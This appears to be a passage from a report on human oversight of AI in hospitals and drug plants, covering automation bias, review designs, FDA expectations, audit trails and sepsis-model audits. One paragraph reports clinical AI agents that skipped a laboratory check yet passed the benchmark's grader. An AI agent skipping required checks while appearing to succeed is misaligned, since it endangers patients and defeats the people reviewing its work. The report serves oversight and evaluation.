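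In another small study, false AI marks misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. False marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. The experts in Dratsch's experiment did much worse, perhaps because they had come to trust the AI after ten correct suggestions, or because a false mark on a blood vessel is easier to refute than a rating. A hospital shouldn't make its most junior doctors the only check on an AI tool, but it can't assume that its senior doctors won't be misled.

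### Ways to organise a review

A hospital can change how people review as well as who does it. The table shows the estimated time that several review designs would take for the 1,000 daily drafts. The estimates start from the 4.5 minutes clinicians needed on average to edit a draft in a simulation cited by *For the record*. The other times are assumptions.

| Design | Staff hours a day | Assumption |
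|---|---|---|
| One full review | 75 | 4.5 minutes a draft |
| Second full review | 75 more | The same again |
| Judge first, then see the AI's answer | 33 more | Two minutes to write down a conclusion |
| Written reason for each acceptance | 6 more | 20 seconds each |
| Links from each claim to its source | 14 more | Five links opened per draft, ten seconds each |
| Planted errors | Under 1 more | Ten extra drafts a day |
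| Risk-based review | 30 in total | The riskiest 200 drafts, nine minutes each |

In a **judge-first** review, the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* used this order with 20 chest X-rays. Doctors said whether they saw a collapsed lung, then looked at the AI's mark and said whether they would order a CT scan. The main argument for this order is that the AI can't influence an answer the doctor has already given, although the doctor can still abandon a correct one. There is little direct evidence that judging first reduces harmful errors.

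Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's output shows how often both are wrong on the same cases. Suppose a doctor and a model are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong on about 10. If they are both wrong on 80, comparing their answers will not correct those 80, however carefully it is done. A hospital could measure this overlap on a few hundred cases, then have doctors judge first only for high-risk decisions, because doing so for every decision would cancel much of the time the AI saves.

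Software that asks staff for a reason only when they override it makes accepting its output the easier choice. Asking for a reason to accept as well removes that advantage, but the evidence for doing so is indirect and not very encouraging. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that a 2014 trial of cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make clinicians stop and reconsider, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Staff may also paste the same phrase into every box. A narrower question, such as which blood result supports the diagnosis, is harder to answer without looking at the results.

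AI output should link each claim to its source. According to Liu and colleagues, people defer to AI more when its output is difficult to verify. Linking each sentence of a clinical note to the matching part of the recorded conversation makes the note quicker to check. In a drug plant, each limit in a draft procedure could link to the approved specification.

Such links differ from explanations of how a model reached its answer, which have a poor record. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations based on medical images. They showed clinicians in 13 US states AI predictions with or without explanations, and some of the models were deliberately biased. AI help raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4%, but accuracy fell seriously with the biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could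 be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians didn't recover even when the explanations showed those models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Explanations may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction brought accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

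Source links don't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. To find omissions, someone has to check that each important item in the conversation appears in the note. Software can list possible omissions, but AI checkers also tend to overlook them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that an AI judge with an improved prompt found more omissions in real notes than a simpler judge did, with half the false-alarm rate, after the researchers reset the improved judge's thresholds.

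A hospital can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in AI drafts. If it adds ten flawed drafts a day for five days and reviewers catch 30 of the 50, their estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. The software must keep these drafts out of patients' records, even if a doctor signs them. Planted errors tend to be too easy to catch. One AI judge in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* scored 0.939 on errors that the researchers had constructed but 0.827 on errors that physicians had curated, and human reviewers may well show a similar gap.

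Two reviewers can also estimate the number of errors without planting any. If each finds 30 errors and they have 18 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 18, or 50. But this works only if they miss errors independently. If both find the same 30 and miss the same 20, the formula gives a total of 30, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that its reviewers caught everything.

**Full or partial review.** Reading a random 10% of drafts would take 7.5 hours a day and catch about 3 of the 50 errors. This is a reasonable way to measure the error rate, but it protects patients very poorly. A risk-based sample can do much better if the hospital knows which drafts are risky. Suppose the riskiest 200 drafts, perhaps those that change a medicine, contain 30 of the 50 errors. If reviewers spend twice as long on each of these drafts and catch 90% of their errors, 23 errors get through in total.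 That is nearly as few as with a full review, in less than half the time.

The MASAI mammography trial is probably the best evidence that people can safely check less. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading cut the screen-reading workload by 44% compared with standard double reading. If workload means the number of readings, each woman's mammogram got about 1.1 human readings on average instead of two. There was no sign that more cancers were missed. It took a trial of more than 100,000 women to establish this for one task and one system.

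For some writing tasks, full review may take longer than doing the work by hand. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), from Dartmouth, describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, which found that doctors may spend more time editing AI replies than they would spend writing their own. In New York, 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). If staff read every draft and use one in five, the tool breaks even only when each used draft saves five times as long as a draft takes to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that live pilots of such tools saved time inconsistently, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

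### Software as the second reviewer

A program may be a better second reviewer than another person if it misses different errors from the first reviewer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested this by inserting faults into records of actions taken by AI agents that carry out clinical tasks. A checker with fixed rules caught 71% of the faults, and a majority vote among six AI judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, about as many as expected if their misses were unrelated.

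The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of planted faults but accepted all 38 runs in which an agent had skipped a laboratory check. In runs without planted faults, the rule checker flagged 9 of the 587 runs that the grader had accepted. In those nine, the agents were right not to place an order, but they hadn't retrieved the result that would justify that decision, so a reviewer who looks only at the final answer would approve them all.

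AI can also check human work. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two language models working in sequence found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document in cancer guidelines. They also flagged problems that human reviewers had missed, including invalid scoring formulas. The researchers suggest having experts write the recommendations and AI check them. But the models needed explicit instructions to look for errors. When asked only to update a guideline, they tended to copy its existing mistakes.

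### How much review does FDA expect?

In its letter to Purolea, FDA required an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, has since told companies generally that an expert must clear AI output before anyone acts on it, as quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Neither statement specifies how thorough the review must be.

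On one reading, the quality unit has to examine every output in full. The word "any" supports this, and a plant can't tell in advance which output will be wrong. On the other reading, the plant can review less as it proves the tool more reliable. The lawyers think this more flexible standard could encourage innovation, because full review removes much of AI's efficiency. They don't claim that FDA has adopted it, and they point out that quality staff have little reason to review less while FDA could hold them responsible for violations.

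The wording favours the stricter reading, at least on whether each output needs clearance. It allows more discretion over how closely to examine each one. The difference between the two readings hardly matters for production documents, because the quality unit has to approve them anyway, and a plant that drafts 20 procedures a month could spend three hours checking each one, or 60 hours in total.

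The dispute matters more for a tool that produces many small outputs. If an AI agent sorts 3,000 customer complaints a month by severity, reviewing each for ten minutes would take 500 hours. To scale its review, a plant might sign off on every rating but investigate only some in depth. It should then concentrate on complaints the agent rated minor, since the most dangerous mistake is rating a serious complaint as minor.

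"Proven reliability" is also a demanding standard. By the same arithmetic as for cracked vials, a plant needs 299 correct outputs in a row to show an error rate below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. These figures assume that checkers catch every mistake. If they catch only 60%, finding no errors in 299 outputs shows only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. A vendor's update to the model could make the evidence obsolete.

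FDA's drug centre has listed new guidance for 2026 that might clarify some of this. The lawyers think a voluntary programme for assessing AI tools is more likely than direct regulation. Until then, a plant would take a considerable legal risk by letting an agent's recommendations take effect without a person's approval.

### When the reviewer makes the output worse

Reviewers also change things that were right. In the invented hospital, 950 of the 1,000 drafts are correct. If reviewers fix 30 bad drafts but introduce errors into about 3% of the good ones, they do as much harm as good. As the software improves, it takes fewer reviewer errors to cancel the benefit of review. If only 10 drafts are wrong and reviewers fix 6, they cancel the benefit by introducing errors into 0.6% of the correct drafts.

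Some trials suggest this concern is real. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 barely helped the doctors who had it, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors who used conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). In the Pakistan trial, the model alone also did better than the trained doctors who used it. On these written cases, patients would apparently have done better if doctors had copied the model's answer.

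One reply is that these trials didn't test review, because the doctors could consult the model as they liked but nobody gave them a finished answer to check. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. Written cases also supply the relevant facts, whereas on a ward someone has to examine the patient and notice that a blood result is missing. Average scores can hide rare but dangerous errors.

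Results also depend on the task. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) report in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* that a 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine* gave doctors GPT-4 for decisions about managing patients and found a 6.5% improvement. In their own trial, nine general cardiologists used past records to assess 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with AMIE, a system Google built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Heart specialists then graded both assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

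Specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments that cardiologists made with the AI system AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The specialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. The cardiologists said AMIE saved time in about half the cases and caused delays in 18.7%.

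Cardiologists reported a hallucination that was likely to matter clinically in seven of the 107 cases. AMIE sometimes corrected itself when challenged, for instance after inventing a finding on a heart scan. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually identify hallucinations, but the count includes only those the cardiologists noticed. The trial is decent evidence that a cardiologist does better with AMIE than without it, but it didn't grade AMIE's assessments on their own, so it doesn't show whether the cardiologist did better than AMIE alone.

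Some tasks don't need a reviewer for each case. Sánchez reports that in an older trial of 900 people with diabetes, an autonomous system for detecting eye disease identified 87.2% of people who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. It met the targets agreed with the FDA without a specialist checking its answers. The task was narrow, and the researchers could compare each answer with a reliable diagnosis. A discharge summary has no comparable reference to check against, and it can contain a much wider range of mistakes.

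To find out whether its reviewers improve AI drafts, a hospital can keep each draft alongside the signed version and have experts count the errors in both without knowing which is which. If reviewers fixed 30 drafts and made 5 worse, the review is worth having, but if they made 28 worse, adding a second reviewer of the same kind would probably waste money.

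## Keeping an audit trail

A hospital can compare AI drafts with signed notes only if it has kept the drafts. An audit trail is good enough if a stranger could use it a year later to work out what data the AI received, what it produced, who saw the output and what they did.

An institution can test this by picking 29 decisions at random from about a year ago and asking someone from another department to reconstruct each one from the records alone. If that person succeeds every time, the institution can be 95% confident that more than 90% of its records are good enough, by the same arithmetic as for cracked vials. A single failure can reveal a missing field, so a hospital without time to check 29 decisions can still learn something from checking five.

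### What to record

| | Predictive model, such as a sepsis score | Language model, such as a drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| What it received | Each input, with the times of measurement and arrival, and any missing inputs | The full prompt, including standing instructions, and any documents the tool retrieved, with their versions |
| Its configuration | Model version and alert threshold | Model version and settings, such as the amount of randomness |
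| What it produced | The score | The complete output, before anyone edited it |
| Who saw it | Time of display, and who opened it | Time of display, and who opened it |
| What they did | Response, and the reason for any override | Edits, signatory and time of signature |

Ko (2026), of Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, draws a similar distinction. Her proposed controls for predictive tools include thresholds, drift and the burden of alerts, while those for generative tools include traceable sources, version management and human verification.

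The hospital should log scores below the threshold as well as alerts. Otherwise, when the model misses a patient with sepsis, nobody can tell whether the score was just under the threshold or the model never calculated one. The trail also has to hold the values the model received. If a laboratory corrects a blood result the next day, a trail that only links to the patient's record will show the corrected value.

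A reviewer can check a fixed predictive model's record by running the stored inputs through the same version and comparing the scores, if the institution has kept that version. A language model may produce different text from the same prompt, so the institution has to store the original output. It also has to record which documents the tool retrieved, because replacing the model won't fix a wrong limit that came from an outdated specification.

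Each AI agent needs a log of every system it opened and every change it made. Ryan Meehan of the compliance firm Schellman says hospitals should also be ready to show auditors how they decided to configure their agents, IT Brew reports.

### Two completed records

Both of these records are invented. In the first, a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert for a patient who later needs antibiotics.

| Field | Entry |
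|---|---|
| Patient | Coded number 4471, age 67, surgical ward |
| Model | Sepsis model 3.2.1 |
| Inputs | Pulse 118, temperature 37.9°C and blood pressure 98/60, all at 02:05; white cell count 14.1, collected at 20:10 and available at 21:25 |
| Missing input | Lactate, not measured |
| Score and threshold | 0.71; alert at 0.60 |
| Displayed | 02:07, ward nurse's screen |
| Opened | 02:19, by nurse K. Osei under her own login |
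| Response | Dismissed at 02:21 |
| Reason | "Pain after surgery. Examined, no sign of infection." |
| Later events | Doctor called at 04:40, blood cultures at 04:55, antibiotics at 05:10 |

The alert relied on a blood result that was almost six hours old, and it stayed unopened for 12 minutes. Antibiotics started about three hours after the alert appeared. The nurse dismissed it two minutes after opening it. She may have only glanced at the chart, or she may have just come from the bedside. The record doesn't show how carefully she examined the patient, because the software records clicks and much of a nurse's work happens away from the screen.

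The second record is for a vial-filling procedure that a language model drafted.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | Filling procedure FP-112, draft 1 |
| Requested by | M. Ruiz, process engineer, 9 June, 10:42 (UTC+2) |
| Model and settings | Vendor's model, version dated 14 April; randomness set to zero; standing instructions, version 7 |
| Prompt | Full text on file |
| Retrieved documents | Specification SP-40, version 6; old procedure FP-098, version 3 |
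| Output | 14 pages, stored unedited |
| Edits | Step 22: maximum speed changed from 300 to 240 vials a minute. Reason: the draft used the limit in FP-098, which SP-40 replaced |
| Review | A. Lindqvist, quality unit, checked every limit against SP-40 on 11 June |
| Signature | A. Lindqvist, "approved for use", 12 June, 15:05 (UTC+2) |
| Signed text | FP-112, version 1, with its hash |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code, so the plant can check, by comparing codes, that the procedure on the filling line is the one the quality unit signed.

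The edit to step 22 is the most useful entry because it shows that the tool can still draw on an outdated procedure in the plant's document library, which may have affected other drafts. If the plant had kept only the signed version, it would have the correct limit but no evidence of this problem.

### Which rules apply now

US drug plants must follow 21 CFR 11.10(e), in eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) covers computerised systems in European plants, and PIC/S's *Annex 11* (July 2025) is a proposed replacement. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out an additional duty under the EU AI Act for deployers of high-risk systems.

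| Rule | What to log | How long to keep it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Date and time of operator entries and actions that create, modify or delete electronic records | At least as long as the record itself | Yes |
| Annex 11 (2011) | Changes and deletions relevant to GMP, depending on risk, with the reason | No set period | Yes, as guidance on GMP law |
| Draft Annex 11 (2025) | All manual user interactions; for changes, the old and new values and the reason | As long as the plant must keep the data | No |
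| AI Act, Article 26 | Logs that the system generates automatically, if the deployer controls them | At least six months | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 |

The US rule is the firmest of those in force. Under it, new entries must not hide old ones, and FDA can inspect and copy the trail. Under the 2011 annex, plants need only consider building in an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. Veterinary medicines are now regulated more strictly. Their EU manufacturing rules, including those on computerised systems and data integrity, have been directly applicable law since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

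The draft would make audit trails a standard feature of any system in which users can change data or settings. The annex would grow from 5 pages to 19, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). Paris reports that the draft drew about 2,900 comments, which the drafters were still reviewing in April 2026. EMA scheduled the final text to go to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

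The AI Act's duty to keep logs may not cover some tools even after it starts to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, if one unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, other units of that model can benefit from a grace period. The Act may therefore not require a hospital that buys an established sepsis model in 2029 to keep the logs.

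The Act is also unlikely to settle what a vial camera must log. It treats some AI as high-risk because the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, and a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control. That exclusion would cover a camera that checks whether labels are straight. A camera that looks for glass in an injectable drug is clearly relevant to safety, but it inspects the drug and is not part of a medical device or a toy.

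Six months of logs wouldn't pass the one-year test, and a patient may complain or sue much later than that. The duty also covers only logs the deployer controls. If the vendor stores them, the contract should give the hospital a right to copies and a way to retrieve them if it changes vendor.

The drug rules have a different gap, because regulators wrote them mainly for people who change data. Suppose an AI tool recommends rating a deviation as minor, and the recommendation disappears when the quality officer closes the window. The officer's rating is an operator entry, but the recommendation arguably isn't, so a plant could comply with the audit-trail rules without storing it. Draft Annex 22 would partly close this gap by having plants log a model's confidence scores and keep records of human review. HIPAA requires US hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data, but it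 doesn't specify that those records include AI scores or drafts.

### Reviewing the trail

Reading every entry is rarely practical. If one batch generates 4,000 entries and each takes ten seconds to read, a full review takes about 11 hours. The PIC/S draft says that full review may not be effective and tells plants to concentrate on risky changes, such as repeated tests, omissions and unauthorised departures from the process. The reviewer should not have been directly involved in the work. Much of the job is checking why someone made a change, which is impossible if the only reason staff entered is "correction".

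In a review by exception, software lists the entries that break a set rule, and a person investigates them. A hospital might list alerts that nobody opened within 30 minutes, notes that a doctor signed within ten seconds of opening them, and any change to the alert threshold. If 1% of the 4,000 batch entries are exceptions and each takes three minutes, the review takes two hours. But it finds only the kinds of problem that someone anticipated.

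A random sample can reveal problems that no rule catches, but rare ones require a large sample. If 1% of entries contain such a problem, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 299 has a 95% chance. The reviewer also has to recognise the problem. It makes sense to review exceptions flagged by rules daily or for each batch, and a random sample every month.

The timing of audit trail reviews matters most in a drug plant, because holding a batch is much easier than recalling it. The 2011 annex requires only regular review, although plants should be able to print a record showing whether the data behind a batch release has changed since it was first entered. The draft would require review before release unless the plant could justify the risk of finding a problem later. Reviews that directly affect the release would also have to be available to the Qualified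 Person, the expert who certifies each batch in the EU.

Hospitals could borrow the draft's format for recording machine alarms, since they need to know much the same things about their sepsis alerts. The draft requires a record of each alarm's name and time, when someone acknowledged it, that person's username and role, and any comment they made. Plants would then periodically check whether staff acknowledged alarms promptly and took appropriate action.

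### How trails fail

Shared logins make it impossible to tell who did what. When one nurse on a busy ward logs in and others use her session, every alert they dismiss is recorded under her name. Under the draft, shared accounts violate data integrity unless they are read-only, and a smart card isn't enough by itself if another person could use it. The rule is sensible, but slow logins give staff a reason to ignore it. If logging in takes 20 seconds and a nurse does it 50 times a shift, she loses about 17 minutes. Making logins faster will probably improve compliance more than reminding staff of the rule again.

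Someone may also switch the log off, perhaps because it slows the system during an upgrade, and forget to turn it back on. The draft would require audit trails to stay on and locked. Only an administrator not involved in manufacturing could disable one, and doing so would have to create a log entry. A hospital can also compare the number of scores the model calculated each day with the number in the log. A difference, such as 26,000 scores calculated but only 19,000 logged, means there is a problem.

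Vendors can update a hosted model without changing its name or version number, so an audit trail can look complete even though two identical entries may refer to different models. The draft would have plants agree with outside providers on how they release new versions and whether the plant can test them first. An institution can also run the same 50 test cases every night and store the results. With a fixed predictive model, any change in the scores means something in the system has changed. Language models are harder to monitor this way because their wording may vary even when nothing in the system has changed.

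Some AI output is never logged. Software may calculate a score whenever someone opens the chart and then discard it, or a note-drafting program may overwrite its draft as the doctor types. The hospital should check for this before buying the tool, because the lost output may be impossible to recover.

Finally, an institution can keep good records that nobody reads. Buta's *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* describes the US rule, which dates from 1997, as one of the most under-implemented in regulated computer systems. He writes that many quality and IT teams consider it satisfied once the system logs who changed what and when. This is a practitioner's opinion, but it is plausible, since reviewing a log takes staff time every week and switching one on takes only an afternoon.

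### Storage and privacy

Storing scores costs little. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, an average stay of five days and a new score for each patient every 15 minutes produces 9.6 million scores a year. At two kilobytes each, they take up about 19 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

If a camera takes 20 one-megabyte pictures of each vial, the images from a batch of 100,000 vials take up two terabytes, and those from 200 batches a year take up 400. A plant could keep only the images of every rejected or undecided vial and 1% of the accepted ones. If 5% of vials are rejected or undecided, this would reduce the yearly total to about 24 terabytes, but the plant would have no image for 99% of the vials that reach patients. Unless each vial had its own code, even a complete archive would be of limited use after a complaint, because nobody could match the vial to its pictures.

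For note-drafting tools, privacy is a bigger concern than storage. A recorded consultation may include remarks about a patient's marriage or a relative's illness that the doctor rightly left out of the note. Deleting the recording protects the patient, but then nobody can check whether the draft omitted a symptom. A reasonable compromise is to delete most recordings after a few weeks and keep a small random sample for longer, with the patients' permission. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

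### Staff surveillance and lawsuits

A log of responses to alerts also records how quickly each nurse works. Managers may be tempted to use it to rank staff, and nurses may respond by opening every alert immediately without going to the patient. The log would then show faster responses while care stayed the same or got worse. Hospitals can reduce this risk by reporting figures for whole wards and identifying individual nurses only for coaching or an investigation. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

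In a lawsuit, a log of overrides can mislead people who see only part of it. Suppose a nurse dismisses 40 sepsis alerts in a year and is right to dismiss 36 of them. The court will hear about one of the other four, and will judge that decision already knowing that the patient had sepsis. The log can also be used against someone who accepted AI output, such as a doctor who signed a two-page draft after four seconds.

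If nurses become afraid to dismiss alerts, more patients could get blood tests and antibiotics they don't need after a false alarm. A hospital that logs less to avoid this would lose evidence that could protect its staff, such as the nurse's note that she examined the patient. It would do better to keep the log and be able to show how often the alerts are false.

### Do audit trails reduce errors?

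The case for audit trails is mostly that they help with investigations and act as a deterrent. The US regulation requires policies that hold people responsible for what they sign, "in order to deter record and signature falsification". No controlled study appears to have compared error rates with and without an audit trail.

FDA has cited drug plants for deleted test results and disabled audit trails. These citations can't show how common such problems are, because inspectors look harder at plants they already suspect. They are an even worse measure of whether audit trails work, since a good trail gives inspectors more to find. The AI-related violation FDA cited at Purolea was a missing review rather than a missing log.

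Logs from health records have been more useful for studying how clinicians respond to AI. Penda Health used its logs to find out how often clinicians left red warnings unresolved, and then to coach the clinicians. That is a good reason to keep logs and act on them. But Penda tracked the warnings for clinicians with and without the tool, so logging alone can't explain the lower error rate among those who had the tool.

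A hospital could test the effect of reviewing logs, though perhaps not of keeping them. It could start weekly reviews on different wards in random order and compare how quickly staff respond to correct alerts before and after the reviews begin. Drug plants could run a similar test of sampling, as long as every batch still gets the legally required review.

An audit trail may deter someone from falsifying a test result, but it probably does little to prevent automation bias, because a nurse who trusts a wrong score believes she is doing the right thing. For mistakes like hers, the trail is mainly useful afterward. If the score was wrong because laboratory results had stopped reaching the model at 6 p.m., the hospital can use the trail to list every other patient with an outdated score and have someone examine them that night.

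## Auditing how a tool performs in use

Audit trails from many individual patients can together show how well a tool works. To audit a sepsis model's performance, the auditor chooses measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value, establishes which patients had sepsis, and selects charts to read. The auditor then compares the results with limits the hospital set in advance, examines groups of patients separately, and reports to someone who can change the threshold or withdraw the model. The hospital repeats the audit on a schedule, and sooner if the vendor updates the model or the laboratory replaces an analyser.

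These steps sound routine, but competent people can follow them on the same model and get very different answers.

### What audits of the Epic sepsis model found

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model caught only a third of the sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of stays. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it caught. The other 183 had not received them in time, which amounts to one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

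Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). One of the researchers said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A later study found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

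In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions depended partly on a doctor already suspecting sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, setting the alert threshold for each system so that the model caught 60% of cases.

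| Health system | Area under the curve, version 2 | Threshold (0–100) | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out of the test | Sensitivity if those count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same measure, with a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%, so the new version is better. It still needs local testing, because a hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

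The last two columns deserve more attention than they usually get. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This is a fair test of the software, but a ward manager wants to know what share of all sepsis patients the alert will catch, and at Michigan that works out closer to 42%.

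In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 were still using version 1, by Epic's count.

Even a good model's measured accuracy depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and scored it against three definitions. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, 2.9% of 198,494 visits involved sepsis and the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.89. Under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 1.2% of visits involved sepsis and the AUC was 0.94. Under the definition used for public health surveillance, 2.0% did and the AUC was 0.85. A hospital that switched definitions between audits could record a large drop in accuracy with no change in the model.

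An audit's result also depends on whether the auditor counts patients or predictions. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and most audits use each patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from three Boston-area hospitals, evaluated an untuned copy of version 2 both ways. The area under the curve was 0.86 when counting patients, with six false alerts for every true one. It was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when the study checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The hourly method is closer to what nurses experience, but counting patients is adequate if an alert only puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay.

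Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that an early false alarm often silenced a later, correct one. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore audit the alerts staff see as well as the tool's scores.

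### How many charts to read

If a hospital checks 300 AI-drafted notes and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at roughly three divided by the number checked when no errors are found. In a hospital that drafts 1,000 notes a day with AI, a rate just under 1% would mean almost ten serious errors daily.

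Measuring sensitivity is harder still, because only patients with sepsis count towards it. Suppose 2% of a hospital's admitted patients develop sepsis. An auditor who reads 1,000 random charts will find about 20 cases. If the model flagged 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, give or take 18 percentage points. At 15 minutes a chart, the review takes 250 hours and can't distinguish an excellent model from a mediocre one. Halving the margin of error would take four times as long.

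An auditor who reads a larger share of flagged patients' charts to find more cases can overestimate how many cases the model catches. Suppose the model flagged 2,000 patients, 320 of them correctly, and missed 80 cases among the other 18,000, so it caught 80% of all cases. The auditor reads 500 charts from each group and finds 80 cases among the flagged patients and two among the rest. Without adjusting for the sampling, the auditor would calculate that the model caught 80 of 82 cases, or 98%.

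That figure is wrong because each flagged chart represents four patients and each unflagged chart represents 36. Multiplying by these weights gives 320 cases caught and 72 missed, a sensitivity of 82%. The weighting removes the bias, but the estimate of missed cases depends on only two charts, and a third such chart would have lowered the estimated sensitivity to 75%.

A better method is to read more charts of patients whom doctors suspected of infection, whether or not the model flagged them. Suppose 2,000 patients had both blood cultures and antibiotics, including 380 of the 400 cases.

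| How the auditor picks 1,000 charts | Cases found | Sensitivity before correction | After correction | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 80% | Not needed | 18 points |
| 500 flagged, 500 not flagged | 82 | 98% | 82% | About 21 points |
| 500 with cultures and antibiotics, 500 without | About 95 | 80% | 80% | About 8 points |

The same weights of 4 and 36 apply to the last design, so if the auditor found one missed case among the patients nobody suspected, the estimate would drop from 80% to 73%. The chance of this is about one in ten. Leaving that group out would exclude the patients whom both the doctors and the model overlooked. Automated definitions such as Sepsis-3 exclude them because they count only patients who had cultures and antibiotics.

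The second design is still useful for estimating the positive predictive value, because reviewing 500 flagged charts instead of 100 narrows the margin of error from about 7 points to about 3.

Chart reviewers should not see the model's scores, since a high score could sway a borderline diagnosis. If software applies the diagnostic definition instead, someone has to check the software. Dutta and colleagues checked it on 35 randomly chosen records. Even if the software was right about all 35, it could still have been wrong about up to 8% of patients.

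### Limits fixed in advance, and subgroups

A limit is useful only if it rarely triggers by chance. *SMART*, a format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which a hospital reviews its model quarterly and revalidates it if the area under the curve falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10%. If the 10% is relative, the prevalence limit is a poor trigger for a single hospital. A hospital with 400 sepsis cases a year expects 100 a quarter, and chance alone would move that count by more than 10 in roughly 30% of quarters.

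The hypothetical limit for withdrawing the sepsis model, a positive predictive value below 15% for two consecutive months, is more reliable. Suppose staff check 30 alerts a month and the true value is still 25%. About one month in ten would fall below 15% by chance, but both months in any given consecutive pair would do so only about 1% of the time. However, waiting for the second month keeps a model that really has deteriorated in use for an extra month.

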